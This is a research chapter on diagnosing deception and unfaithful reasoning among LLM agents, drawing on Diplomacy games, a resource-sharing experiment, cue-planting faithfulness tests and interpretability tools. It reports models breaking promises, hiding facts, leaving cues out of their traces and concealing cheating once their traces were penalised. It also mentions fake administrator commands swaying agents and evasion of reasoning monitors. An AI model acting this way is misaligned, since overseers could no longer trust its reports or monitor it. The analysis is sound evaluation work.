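Agents that misstate their limits can ruin a bargain, but a false statement alone doesn't establish conflict, because agents also make false statements by mistake. They can also mislead each other without writing anything false. In the exchange about the server, agent B claimed that its part took seven hours to run, but the log showed five. To call the claim deceptive, an evaluator has to show that it was false or misleading, that B did not believe it, and that B wrote it to change what A believed.

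### Lying and deceiving

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. The speaker needs no particular aim, so even an ironic remark is usually a lie. Ordinary usage is a little stricter. Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay told people eight stories and asked which of them contained a lie. The most important factor was whether the speaker believed the statement, but it also mattered whether the statement was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive.

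Deception depends on what the listener comes to believe. In Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another one that would have brought the listener closer to the truth. Write μ(*m*) for the listener's beliefs after message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, one that leaves the truth at least possible, such that

μ(*m*) = *p* μ(*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

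where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, *m* gives the listener a diluted version of what *n* would have given.

Suppose B's part takes five hours, and A thinks that five, six and seven are equally likely. A believes what B says and infers nothing from silence.

| B's message | A's probability for five hours | Lie? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
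| "Five hours." | 1 | No | No |
| "Six hours at most." | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| No message | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| "Seven hours." | 0 | Yes | Yes |

"Six hours at most" is true, and A knows more after reading it. It is still deceptive, because B could have given A the exact figure, five hours. A lie can also fail to deceive. If A knows that B always adds two hours, A will correctly infer five hours from "seven".

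*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception partly by the speaker's intention. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it. The paper defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false.

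The two definitions can give different results for the same message. If B writes "six hours at most" and A reserves six hours, A is acting on the false belief that B needs six. Under the 2023 definition, B deceived A if it wrote the message to get the extra hour, but not if it was only being imprecise. Under Sobel's definition, the message is deceptive either way. Sobel's speaker also knows the truth, while the 2023 definition requires only that the speaker does not believe the claim. An agent that confidently states a figure with no idea whether it is right could therefore count as deceiving under the 2023 definition.

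The definition that requires intent is more useful for diagnosing conflict, because careless wording between willing partners is weak evidence of their aims. But even intentional deception isn't always hostile. Sobel mentions a doctor who keeps the details of a terminal diagnosis from a patient. A coder should therefore record harm to the listener separately from deception.

### What a log can settle

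| What the evaluator must show | What a log can settle | What the evaluator must infer |
|---|---|---|
| The content was false or misleading | Whether the claim matched the facts | What the wording implied |
| The speaker did not believe it | What the agent had seen or read | Whether the agent took that information into account |
| The speaker aimed to mislead | Who stood to gain | Whether the gain was the reason for the message |

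The second row is harder to apply to language models than to people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An agent may have read the right figure ten messages ago and still write the wrong one without disbelieving it in any real sense.

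The third row causes the most trouble. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and then conceals the trade. An observer who saw only those runs would call the system deceitful, but the second toss doesn't depend on the first or on what the user will believe.

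Language models have a similar source of accidental falsehoods. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It can therefore produce a false answer even when the true one was much more probable. An evaluator with access to the model can rerun the same prompt many times to see whether the false answer is typical. A false answer that recurs can still be an honest error, because the model may have learned a misconception in training.

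Shkolnikov suggests comparing errors that help the speaker with errors that don't. In the trading example, denying a real trade protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened brings no advantage. A model that makes both errors equally often is probably unreliable rather than deceptive. The same comparison works for B. If it overstates its running time in 20 of 100 tasks and understates it in 18, it is bad at estimating. If the figures are 35 and 3, it may be overstating to get extra server time, although an agent that pads its estimates out of caution would produce the same pattern.

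### Asking the speaker

Researchers have tried to find out more directly what a speaker believes by studying Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. Players need allies to make progress, but their aims eventually conflict. They negotiate before each turn and then submit their orders simultaneously, so an ally can turn on them without warning.

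Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, asked human players to label each message they sent as truthful or not, and asked recipients to record whether they believed it. Senders marked about 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies. A program that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients did, but the recipients missed most of them.

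The two labels together distinguish cases that look alike in a transcript.

| | Recipient believed it | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked it truthful | Successful communication | Unfounded mistrust |
| Sender marked it a lie | Successful deception | Failed deception |

Identifying unfounded mistrust is especially useful for diagnosis. If agent A honestly promises to work with agent B and B doesn't believe it, the plan can fail through miscoordination, as in the stag hunt. Without a label recording that A was honest, an evaluator could easily conclude that B had detected a lie.

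Sender labels are strong evidence of what a human speaker believed, but they don't show why the speaker lied. A player who expects an attack, for example, may lie only for protection. A promise made sincerely keeps its "truthful" label even if the player breaks it an hour later. A player who keeps quiet about an attack sends no message to label.

A language model's label for its own message is doubtful evidence of whether it was lying. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is told to pick a number secretly, reply only "DONE", and reveal the number later. If it answers "7", it may have chosen that number only when asked. A model that labels its own message as a lie may likewise be producing a plausible label after the fact. Asking for the label before the message avoids this problem but may put the idea of lying into the prompt.

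Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, compared the language of human Diplomacy players whose alliances ended in betrayal with that of players whose alliances lasted. Sudden changes in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk of future plans between the two players tended to come before a betrayal, even when the victim suspected nothing. A program using these signs was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its errors were equally common in both directions, its prediction of a betrayal would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

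### Diplomacy between language models

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play the full game of Diplomacy and negotiate in ordinary language. For four models playing France, one GPT-4o judge found the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If there were several candidates, only the one the judge was most confident about counted. A second GPT-4o judge checked whether France's next orders kept the promise. Failing to act could count as breaking it.

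Over eight games each, the models broke an average of between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are not comparable with the 5% for people, because that is the share of all messages that their senders considered lies, and a player can break many promises without lying often.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
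| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The table shows the share of promises broken, by type. Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests that models understand the strategic drawbacks of a promise, because they break the promises that would limit them most. The pattern could also arise because a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to issue the right order to keep a promise of attack or support. With basic prompts, Mistral Small told its units to stay where they were in 58.9% of its orders. A model with that habit will keep most promises of neutrality and break most promises to attack, whatever its strategy. In the benchmark games, the software also rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some broken promises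 may be competence failures, though the rejected orders are too few to explain most of them.

The mix of promises also affects the comparison between models. Based on the rates above and how often it made each type of promise, Qwen3 broke about 44% of its promises overall. With the same mix as Kimi K2, which promised far more attacks, it would have broken about 48%. More than half of the gap between the two models therefore comes from what they promised rather than how reliably they kept each type of promise.

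The coding is not very reliable. Three versions of the GPT-4o judge, which differed only in their randomness settings, reached a kappa of 0.5 on 50 messages. That is low for a model compared with itself, and Duffy and colleagues report no human coding for comparison.

They did not code lies in these games. Lying appears only in a separate experiment, where they told the model playing Turkey to win over its enemies by one of six methods. Lies worked 11% of the time and fake administrator commands 31%. These results give some indication of how easily the other players' model, Mistral Small, could be misled, but not of whether Turkey's model would have chosen to lie.

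### More false messages from agents with the same goal

Players' aims always conflict in Diplomacy, so the game can't show whether agents deceive less when their aims don't conflict. Shi, Zhang and colleagues varied the agents' aims in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the same experiment in more detail.

Four agents, all running on GPT-5.4, moved between four regions and gathered food, water and gold. They could deposit supplies in a shared settlement, which used one unit of food and one of water per round and died if either ran out. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region. In each round it wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then acted. In one condition all the agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive, in another they all had the goal of finishing with the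 most resources, and in a third their goals were mixed. Fifty games of ten rounds in each condition produced 6,000 agent-rounds in total.

A program compared each report with a log of what its sender had personally seen. It coded three kinds of deception: inventing something, claiming that nothing had happened when something had, and describing large amounts in vague terms. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agent's private plan included the deception. If an agent planned to withhold information and then sent nothing, that round also counted as premeditated.

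| | Shared goal | Mixed goals | Rival goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Premeditated agent-rounds | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those without a deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

The agents with no reason to mislead each other sent the most deceptive messages, but their plans rarely mentioned deception. In one example, from a smaller model, an agent whose goal was for the settlement to survive was in a forest that had one unit of food and no water. It reported three units of water there. This was very likely an error, because a false report of water could only hurt the agent's goal, and it was the first round, when nobody had written to the agent yet.

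Some of the messages coded as deceptive were true. Shi wanted to measure claims that went beyond what an agent had seen itself, and so coded a true report about a region the agent had never visited as an invention. Agents with a shared goal wrote twice as often as rivals, so they probably had more second-hand news to pass on. Second-hand news may also partly explain why inventions rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 32–41% in the last, although supplies were also running down.

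The deceptive share varied more with an agent's position than with its goal. Among agents that all wanted the settlement to survive, it ranged from 18% for the first agent to 39% for the fourth. That gap is about three times the one between agents with shared goals and agents with rival goals. Shi suspects that position or turn order explains it.

Deceptive messages were therefore not more common when the agents' goals conflicted. Taken at face value, the rates per agent-round make a deceptive message about three times as likely when agents share a goal. That ratio is not a sound basis for diagnosing a failure, because the settlement survived in 147 of the 150 games. But the result does show that an evaluator can't assume a deceptive message is evidence of conflicting goals.

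### What the rivals kept to themselves

The last two rows of the table combined show that agents planned a deception and then sent a deceptive message in 1.8% of agent-rounds with a shared goal, 1.5% with mixed goals and 1.8% with rival goals. Planned false messages were therefore about equally rare whatever the agents' goals. Planned withholding rose about eightfold, from 2.9% of agent-rounds with a shared goal to 22.9% with rival goals, though these include some rounds in which the agent sent a truthful but incomplete report. In this experiment, nearly all the difference in planned deception between rivals and partners came from withholding, which someone coding their messages would never see.

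In games that required announcements, models that broke their word had usually planned to. Agents that must announce something can hide their plans only by announcing something false. The rivals mostly stayed silent when they were free to.

The prompt may have raised the 22.9% figure. It told agents to think about what was in their interest "to share or keep private", and asked for a plan that included what they would not share. Some agents may not have planned to withhold anything without this prompting. Every condition used the same wording, so the wording can't by itself explain the difference between conditions.

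The judge also had only the plan and the codes for the agent's messages, not the agent's observations, so it could count a round as premeditated deception even when the agent had nothing worth telling. In one of Shi's examples, a rival planned to keep its next move and its inventory private, and then sent nothing. Most people would call that discretion, and by the 2023 definition it would be deception only if the silence was meant to influence another agent's decision and left that agent with a false belief.

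An appendix to the thesis gives different figures for the same conditions, with 42.35% premeditated rounds among rivals instead of 24.65%. With a shared goal, 32.44% of messages are deceptive, compared with 17.51% with rival goals. Both sets of figures show the same direction of difference, as do the results for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but the exact percentages depend on details of the coding or the runs. The comparison of shared and rival goals included no model from another developer.

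### Coding opportunities to speak

To find what agents withhold, a coder has to start from what they could have said. The unit of coding is therefore an opportunity, when one agent knows a fact that another lacks and could use, and there is still time to send a message. The coder records whether the agent reported the fact accurately, falsely, only in part or not at all. This applies Sobel's definition by comparing the message an agent sent with the one it could have sent.

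In a hypothetical example, agents in two groups each have 100 chances to warn the others about a drought that only they have seen.

| | Shared goal | Rival goals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate warning | 60 | 25 |
| False report | 20 | 5 |
| No report | 20 | 70 |
| False share of messages | 25% | 17% |
| Withheld share of opportunities | 20% | 70% |

The rivals look slightly more honest when judged by the share of their messages that were false, but much worse when judged by the share of warnings they withheld. A withheld warning has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favour of rival goals. Dividing by rounds instead of messages, as Shi also does, makes the rivals look even better, because each silent round adds to the total but never counts as deceptive. To detect withheld warnings, the coder has to count silence as a response.

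The coder also needs to consider how the listener will interpret silence. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance of drought in B's region, and B never reports a drought that isn't happening. If A expects B to report 90% of droughts, hearing nothing lowers A's estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2%. If A expects B to report only 10% of them, the estimate falls only to about 18%. B's silence about a real drought therefore misleads A far more when A relies on B to report droughts.

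Existing codes for omission are often too narrow for this purpose. Shi's program recorded an omission only when an agent claimed that nothing notable had happened. It would count an agent as truthful if the agent mentioned the food in its region but not the approaching drought. Shi excluded such cases because the agent might mention the drought in a later message. A coder who has the log can check whether it did so in time to be useful.

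It also helps to record whether each message was private or public. Among rivals, 43.7% of private messages were deceptive, compared with 16.3% of public ones, though there were only 87 private messages. When an agent warns one partner but not the others, a single code for the round would hide that it used one opportunity to inform a partner and passed up several.

An agent may miss an opportunity to share a fact because it assumed that the others already knew, ran out of messages or lost track of the fact. In Shi's experiment, for example, the agents' memory covered only the previous two rounds. The o3 agents described at the start withheld information even though they shared a goal. Silence is stronger evidence of deliberate withholding if another agent has asked for the fact, if the silent agent's plan mentions keeping it back, or if that agent shares freely whenever sharing suits it.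 Experimenters can also measure withholding directly by having software answer in the agent's place.

Coders also have to decide which facts were worth sharing. An agent in a long task may see thousands of details, and if each one counted as an opportunity to share, every agent would appear to withhold nearly everything. A reasonable test is whether the fact would have changed what another agent did. Coders should list these facts before they learn how the interaction ended, because after a failure almost any unshared fact can look like the one that mattered.

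## Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An agent's private plan is text that a model wrote in response to a prompt, and something else may have produced the agent's action. This is true even when a silent agent's plan mentions keeping a fact back, which makes the silence look deliberate. Suppose agent B works alone and writes, "I worked alone because A might back out." An evaluator who believes this will record fear as the reason and probably diagnose miscoordination. That diagnosis is sound only if B would have worked with A had it not feared that A would back out.

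### Four places where agents state reasons

| Where the reason appears | Intended reader | Most obvious reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Message to another agent | A partner or rival | Strategy: the stated reason can change what the reader does |
| Private plan | The agent itself | Prompt wording: the plan answers the questions that the prompt asked |
| Reasoning trace | Often nobody | Rationalisation: the text may justify a choice that was already settled |
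| Explanation afterwards | The evaluator | Imitation: the model may write what people usually say in such cases |

These problems can occur together. Suppose B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in table 2 and works alone because its payoff is higher that way. It may tell A that it feared being let down, to protect its reputation. Its private plan may describe a deception only because the prompt suggested one, as may have happened in the experiments on stated premeditation. If someone asks B afterwards why it worked alone, it may well cite mistrust. People who let a partner down blame mistrust more often than greed, and models learn from what people write.

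Later explanations have a further weakness, because the model writing one may have little to go on except the transcript, which any other reader could interpret too. In the fishing game described earlier, Claude explained why it had made an announcement that the researchers had in fact written for it.

A trace comes before the action and can influence it, but it is not necessarily impartial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. When a model argues itself into an action, its trace may record the argument accurately but omit what biased the model toward that conclusion.

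### How well people explain themselves

People also give wrong reasons for what they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

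Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the experiment, and found the two much alike. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what causes such behaviour, which an outsider can do just as well.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended the rejected face, sometimes by praising features that their real choice lacked, such as earrings. The researchers later reversed two of people's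 answers in a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. This effect is called choice blindness.

All these people explained themselves after the event. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud while they work can report fairly accurately what they are attending to. A reasoning trace looks more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation, but researchers have to test the models themselves to find out whether it is as accurate.

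### Planting a cue

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers usually test this much as Nisbett and Wilson did, by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the cue presumably changed its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the model acknowledges the cue.

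Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 picked A more often as a result and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, only one mentioned the cue.

Those models are now very old. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models that had learned to reason at length before answering. Averaged over six kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For many individual cues the rate was below 20%. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so an evaluator shouldn't trust a trace more because it looks thorough.

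In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of cue. He ran 498 questions with and without cues, 41,832 runs in total, and the cues changed the answer in 10,276. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

One of the six cues, a user's suggested answer, resembles the proposals that agents routinely make to each other. Models acknowledged this cue in only 53.9% of the cases where it had swayed them, so an agent may often give in to its partner's proposal without saying so in its trace.

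An agent may also be more likely to acknowledge a cue that harmed its answer than one that helped. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents acknowledge messages from partners in the same way, their traces will make those partners look worse than they were.

Which text the evaluator reads also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that models recognise a cue's influence and then suppress mention of it in the answer. The search may exaggerate the gap, because it can count a trace that mentions the cue without admitting to following it, and because final answers are usually much shorter. Still, an evaluator who has only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

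Deciding whether a trace acknowledges a cue is itself a difficult coding task. Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggestions from the user, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06. Small differences between published rates therefore mean little unless the researchers coded the traces in the same way.

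Unfaithful traces also occur without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" and give a different argument for each answer. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but they still did it.

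These rates show how little an evaluator can conclude when a trace doesn't mention something. Suppose it is equally likely beforehand that A's suggestion changed B's decision and that it didn't. B acknowledges such an influence 54% of the time and never reports one that wasn't there. If its trace doesn't mention the suggestion, the probability that the suggestion changed the decision is still

0.46 / (0.46 + 1) = 32%.

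With the highest overall rate in Young's study it would be 9%, and with the lowest 38%.

### When a model has to write in order to think

A model can follow a cue like "a professor favours C" without writing anything about it. The main reply to the low rates is therefore that they come from tasks the model could do without a written trace. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the steps have to be in the text.

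Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They repeated earlier cue experiments but changed the cues so that a model had to work through several steps to benefit from them. The models then revealed in their traces what they were doing. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding of lower faithfulness on harder questions, because the cues in that experiment were easy to follow even when the questions were hard.

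The reply also assumes that the words in the trace mean what they seem to. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a trace can be unfaithful, each needing a different test.

| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer first and then argues for it | Plant a cue and see whether the trace mentions it |
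| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe it | Change or cut the trace and see whether performance suffers as expected |
| Hidden encoding | The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the trace and see whether performance drops |

They found that none of the three leading American developers publishes results for the full set.

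The newest models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without a written trace. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces were still legible. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Faithfulness rates from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to these models.

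The reply hardly applies to the simple games that supply most of the evidence on LLM agents. In the stag hunt, B only has to judge whether its partner is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate, and a current model can surely do that without writing. But an agent whose memory covers only the last two rounds, as in the settlement experiment, can carry out a longer scheme only by writing it down again or working it out afresh. So private plans are probably better evidence of long deceptions than of single choices.

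### Comparing the trace with messages and actions

An evaluator can also check whether what an agent wrote privately fits what it told others and what it did. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 11 models and 50 people in 24 games. A program scored the actions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the stated reasoning and gave each message one of 15 codes, including promises, concessions, misdirection, and a single code for both threats and warnings.

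In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking played ten rounds with GPT-5.1, and both knew when the game would end. The table shows Kimi's scores out of 100.

| | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative action | 95 | 93 | 12 |
| Concern for others in the trace | 88 | 71 | 28 |
| Self-interest in the trace | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Cooperative tone of messages | 91 | 86 | 61 |
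| Strength of commitment in messages | 79 | 55 | 22 |

Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its earlier actions gave almost no sign of this, but its reasoning trace had shown growing self-interest since round 4. Its messages had stayed friendly but become less committal, so under a strict codebook it may not have broken a promise.

The case is suggestive, but Xie and colleagues chose it as an illustration. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should defect in a known last round anyway, because nobody can punish it afterwards. Judging how much the trace adds would require knowing how often self-interest rises in the traces of agents that then keep cooperating.

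The benchmark's overall consistency measure is less useful for this purpose. It is based on how far apart the scores for action, reasoning and communication are. In a simplified poker game, GPT-5 pro scored 88, 92 and 60, so it counts as inconsistent. But the low communication score may mean only that it communicated badly, not that its messages contradicted its reasoning. Xie and colleagues conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models. That holds for GPT-5 pro, but not clearly for Claude Opus 4.5. In the three hardest-level games for which they print scores, the standard deviation across the three scores averages about 3 points for both people and Claude.

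An evaluator learns more when the sources disagree than when they agree. If the reasoning in the trace favors cooperation and the agent then defects, the trace leaves out something that affected the choice, unless the agent made a mistake or the log paired the wrong trace with the action. If the trace, message and action all match, the stated reason may be real, or the model may have chosen the action first and written the trace and message to fit. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they measure the quality and consistency of stated reasoning, not the hidden computation.

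### Changing the reason and replaying the case

A more direct test is to remove the supposed reason and see whether the agent still acts the same way. Suppose B works alone in 40 of 50 replays of the original situation, and usually writes in its traces that A might back out. The evaluator then runs 50 more replays in which the only change is that B learns A has already done its part of the joint task. If B works alone in only 8 of these, fear that A would back out was a real reason for its choice. If B still works alone in 38, something else was driving the choice.

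The evaluator should also change something that B did not mention but that could be a reason, such as the number of points it could gain over A. If that changes B's behaviour more than removing the fear does, the traces left out the more important reason. The change has to be narrow, or it will be unclear which difference mattered, as it was when researchers hid messages in the four-agent stag hunt.

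Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied similar logic to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted what it would decide in a case that differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

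(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they contained information about how the models decided. Using reasoning traces in place of the explanations led to the same conclusion. Mayne and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which had people as well as models make the predictions, also found positive results.

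Much of this information doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The other model's explanation was therefore about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, though the model's own explanation had a small advantage in all five model families.

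Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. An evaluator who coded the first explanation as a principle of non-intervention would have been wrong about why the model made that choice.

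Explanations were least useful in such moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Decisions about promises and fairness are arguably more like the dilemmas than like predicting diabetes. These models also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, whereas an agent in a contest may have one.

Chance limits any test of this kind, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score only 78%. The model's explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. Because answers vary, replaying a case once also proves very little.

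### Reading internal activity

An evaluator with access to the model itself can look for reasons the model never wrote down. While a model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe these activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

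During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for experiments on cooperation because an agent that thinks it is being tested may keep promises it would break elsewhere.

But these descriptions are also written by a language model. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could include invented details and still score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

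Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is cautious about what such tools can do. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on this method, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool that can recognise when a model thinks it is being tested also may not be able to tell whether an agent fears its partner or wants to exploit it.

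### Why rewards and penalties spoil the evidence

All of this assumes that the agent gains nothing from how an evaluator codes its words. If developers reward or penalise agents according to the codes, the agents can improve their scores by changing only what they write. In an invented example, agents' private plans mention withholding information in 60% of failures caused by conflict and 10% of those caused by miscoordination. The developers then penalise plans that mention it.

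| | Mentioned under conflict | Mentioned under miscoordination | Likelihood ratio if mentioned | Likelihood ratio if not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| After, if mentions fall equally | 6% | 1% | 6 | 0.95 |
| After, if they fall most under conflict | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a mention is still strong evidence of conflict, but the evaluator will hardly ever find one. A plan without a mention used to favour miscoordination by more than 2 to 1, but now it provides almost no evidence either way. The third row is worse and perhaps more realistic, because agents that withhold often are penalised more often and so have more chances to learn from it.

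Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a coding model for reasoning traces that revealed an intention to cheat on its tests. With enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Davies and Bearman warn more generally that penalising the content of traces teaches models to hide bad intentions rather than give them up.

Traces can become less faithful even if nobody scores them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a cue earned an undeserved reward. According to Young, the models came to rely on the cue but acknowledged it less than 2% of the time.

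Rewarding good messages causes the same problem. If training rewards requests for clarification, agents that are holding out for their own plan will learn to ask for clarification as readily as confused agents do, and the requests will no longer help to tell the two apart.

Xie and colleagues recommend penalising broken commitments, although they warn that benchmarks can become targets. Such a penalty is harder to evade than one on wording, because it depends on whether an agent's actions match its words. But an agent can avoid it by keeping its promises, making fewer, or phrasing them as loosely as the game-show contestants did. Penalising statements that can be proved false from a log still leaves agents free to say nothing, as the rivals in the settlement experiment mostly did already.

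Developers may still decide that fewer broken promises are worth the loss of evidence. The evaluator then needs other codes for diagnosis that were not used to train the agents. These codes also should not be used to choose between prompts or model versions, because repeatedly keeping the version with the best-looking messages also selects for appearances, though more slowly than training does.

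## Testing whether coded messages explain the failure

Even if nobody has trained the agents on the codes, a type of message that is common in failures may not have caused them. It can still be a useful warning sign, but removing it might not prevent the failures.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it, even when the coder doesn't know the outcome. They propose going back to a point in the run, changing what the agent sees and letting it continue.

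### Why a common message need not be a cause

Agents choose their own messages, which makes it hard to tell whether a message affected behavior. In Cooper and Kühn's pricing game, players who sent threats cheated less, perhaps only because the players who sent them already planned to cooperate. An experimenter can remove this problem on the receiver's side by randomly choosing which messages arrive, as Ismayilov and Potters did when they replaced half of the messages with an empty sheet.

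A third factor, such as task difficulty, can also produce both the message and the failure. Suppose half of an agent team's tasks are hard, and agents ask more questions in those tasks, but asking has no effect on the result.

| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that fail | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share with a question, among failures | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Share with a question, among successes | 60% | 20% | 28% |

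Across all tasks, questions are nearly twice as common in failures as in successes, but telling the agents to stop asking questions would not improve their results.

Coders who know the outcome can add hindsight bias, because even successful interactions contain mistakes for them to find.

### Errors in failed and successful debates

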